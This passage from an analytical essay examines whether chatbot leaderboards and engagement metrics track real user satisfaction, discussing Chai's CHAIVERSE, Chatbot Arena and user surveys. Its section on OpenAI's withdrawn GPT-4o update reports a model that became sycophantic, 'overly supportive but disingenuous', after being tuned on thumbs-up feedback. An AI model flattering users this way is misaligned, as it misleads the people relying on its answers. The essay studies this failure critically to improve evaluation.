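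Chai Research's *CHAIVERSE* (2024) claims that a combination of the competition's top models raised engagement on day 30 by 40% compared with the company's own models, and by 68% compared with GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for the leaderboard, since models that users had rated highly also kept them engaged. But combining the models may have helped as much as choosing the highest-ranked ones, and the company doesn't say how a combination of lower-ranked models would have done. It also gives no margins of error. A table of each model's rank and its users' retention would be far better evidence, and the company presumably has the data to make one.

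### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The discussion so far concerns whether a proxy agrees with other measures at one point in time. The proxy can stop agreeing with them once developers optimise for it. The best-documented recent case is an update that OpenAI made to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew in April 2025. Although this was a product release rather than a competition, OpenAI relied on the same kinds of evidence as a competition organiser.

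ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on these buttons. It called this signal often useful, but said the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company described the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

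OpenAI reports that before release, the update's offline evaluations generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but their hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no deployment evaluations that tracked sycophancy. ISPR's *Perils of presence* quotes OpenAI's account of having to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions, and the company chose to release it.

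OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed something its other measures missed. The A/B tests "didn't have the right signals", according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI admits it screwed up testing its ‘sychophant-y’ ChatGPT update*. Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was trusting evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions.

That judgment is easier to make afterwards. Testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and the public seldom hears about those. A company that held back every release that felt slightly wrong to somebody would release very little. A more workable rule is to investigate what is causing the doubt. The company can ask the testers for examples, then count how often the old and new versions agree with a user who is plainly wrong, and base its decision on those counts.

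OpenAI's account is also limited as evidence, because it is the company's own explanation and no published experiment separates the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. It also doesn't show that a longer A/B test would have caught the problem. People may go on enjoying flattery for months, in which case return visits would have looked good too. To detect this kind of harm, the organiser needs a measure that doesn't depend on whether users are pleased.

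An organiser should withhold at least one measure of satisfaction from entrants. For example, it could contact a small random sample of users two weeks after their conversation and ask whether the chatbot had been worth their time. If scores rose over a season while these answers stayed the same, the score would have stopped tracking satisfaction. The measure works only while entrants cannot train their chatbots on it, so they should not receive the individual answers.

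OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says the company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The aim is sensible, but whether someone has done what they came for is much harder to observe than a click, and the statement doesn't explain how OpenAI measures it.

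### Leaderboard rank and everyday use

Chatbot Arena's founders have always argued that preference votes are closer to real use than a fixed test. When they released 55,000 conversations with votes for a prediction contest, LMSYS (2024) argued that existing benchmarks often fail to capture how people use language models, so a model can do well on them without satisfying its users. The argument has merit, since Arena's voters ask their own questions and each is the best judge of what they wanted from the answer. But it shows only that votes measure something benchmarks miss, not that people would still be satisfied with the winner a month later.

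Landgrebe and Smith (2026), by contrast, argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference leaderboards seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather than how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. They also cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart first noticed this in monetary policy, where statistical patterns tended to collapse when governments tried to use them for control.

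The complaint about long tasks is fair, since early Arena conversations averaged 1.3 turns. The claim about persuasion goes beyond the evidence. Landgrebe and Smith base it on the findings of *The Leaderboard Illusion* about private testing and unequal data, which show how a company might gain an unfair advantage but not why voters prefer one answer to another. Their essay is mainly about whether artificial general intelligence is possible and offers no new data on persuasion.

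The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to compare models' ranks with how well people do with them in everyday use. No published study seems to have done this for task success or wellbeing. The closest evidence is about which chatbots people choose and how satisfied they say they are.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, found that satisfaction was similar across the leading platforms, though users chose them for different reasons and their ratings varied by task. ChatGPT did best for learning and research, for example. On technical tasks, the ratings of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek differed by more than chance would explain (p = 0.005). DeepSeek's users gave its interface and speed middling marks, but many had come because other people recommended it. Only 41 people answered that question about DeepSeek, so its exact score doesn't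 mean much.

If people choose well, chatbots with different ranks should get similar satisfaction scores from their users, so similar scores don't show that rank hardly matters. Suppose that 70% of people would give chatbot A a satisfaction score of 4.2 and chatbot B 3.4, and the other 30% would do the opposite. A would then win 70% of blind votes between the two, a lead of about 147 Arena points. If everyone uses the chatbot they prefer, A will have more users, as the ranking predicts, but average satisfaction will be 4.2 among the users of each chatbot.

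Other considerations weaken even the link between rank and number of users. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a small interview study of people who use several AI models, found that cost and the task sometimes mattered more than how well people thought a model performed. One participant was already spending over $10 a day. Another had used Claude to polish an essay written with ChatGPT. People like these want to know which model to use for each step, which a single overall rank doesn't show.

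Some participants also blamed themselves when an answer was poor. One said that complaining after a lazy prompt was like a bad driver blaming the car. Another reported adding test cases after an unsatisfactory result until the model got it right, instead of switching models. Users with this attitude may keep returning to a chatbot that often gives poor answers, so their loyalty and lack of complaints wouldn't show how well it works.

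Surveys and interviews can't remove the effect of people's own choice of model. An experiment could, by randomly assigning willing users a model for a month and hiding its name. The researchers would record whether users completed their tasks and what they thought of the model at the end. To compare a model near the top of the leaderboard with one ranked well below it, they would need about 1,560 people with each model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in task completion from 50% to 55%. To test whether rank predicts success in general, they would need many models as well as many people. If the true correlation between score and task success were 0.5, they would need about 29 models for an 80% chance of detecting it.
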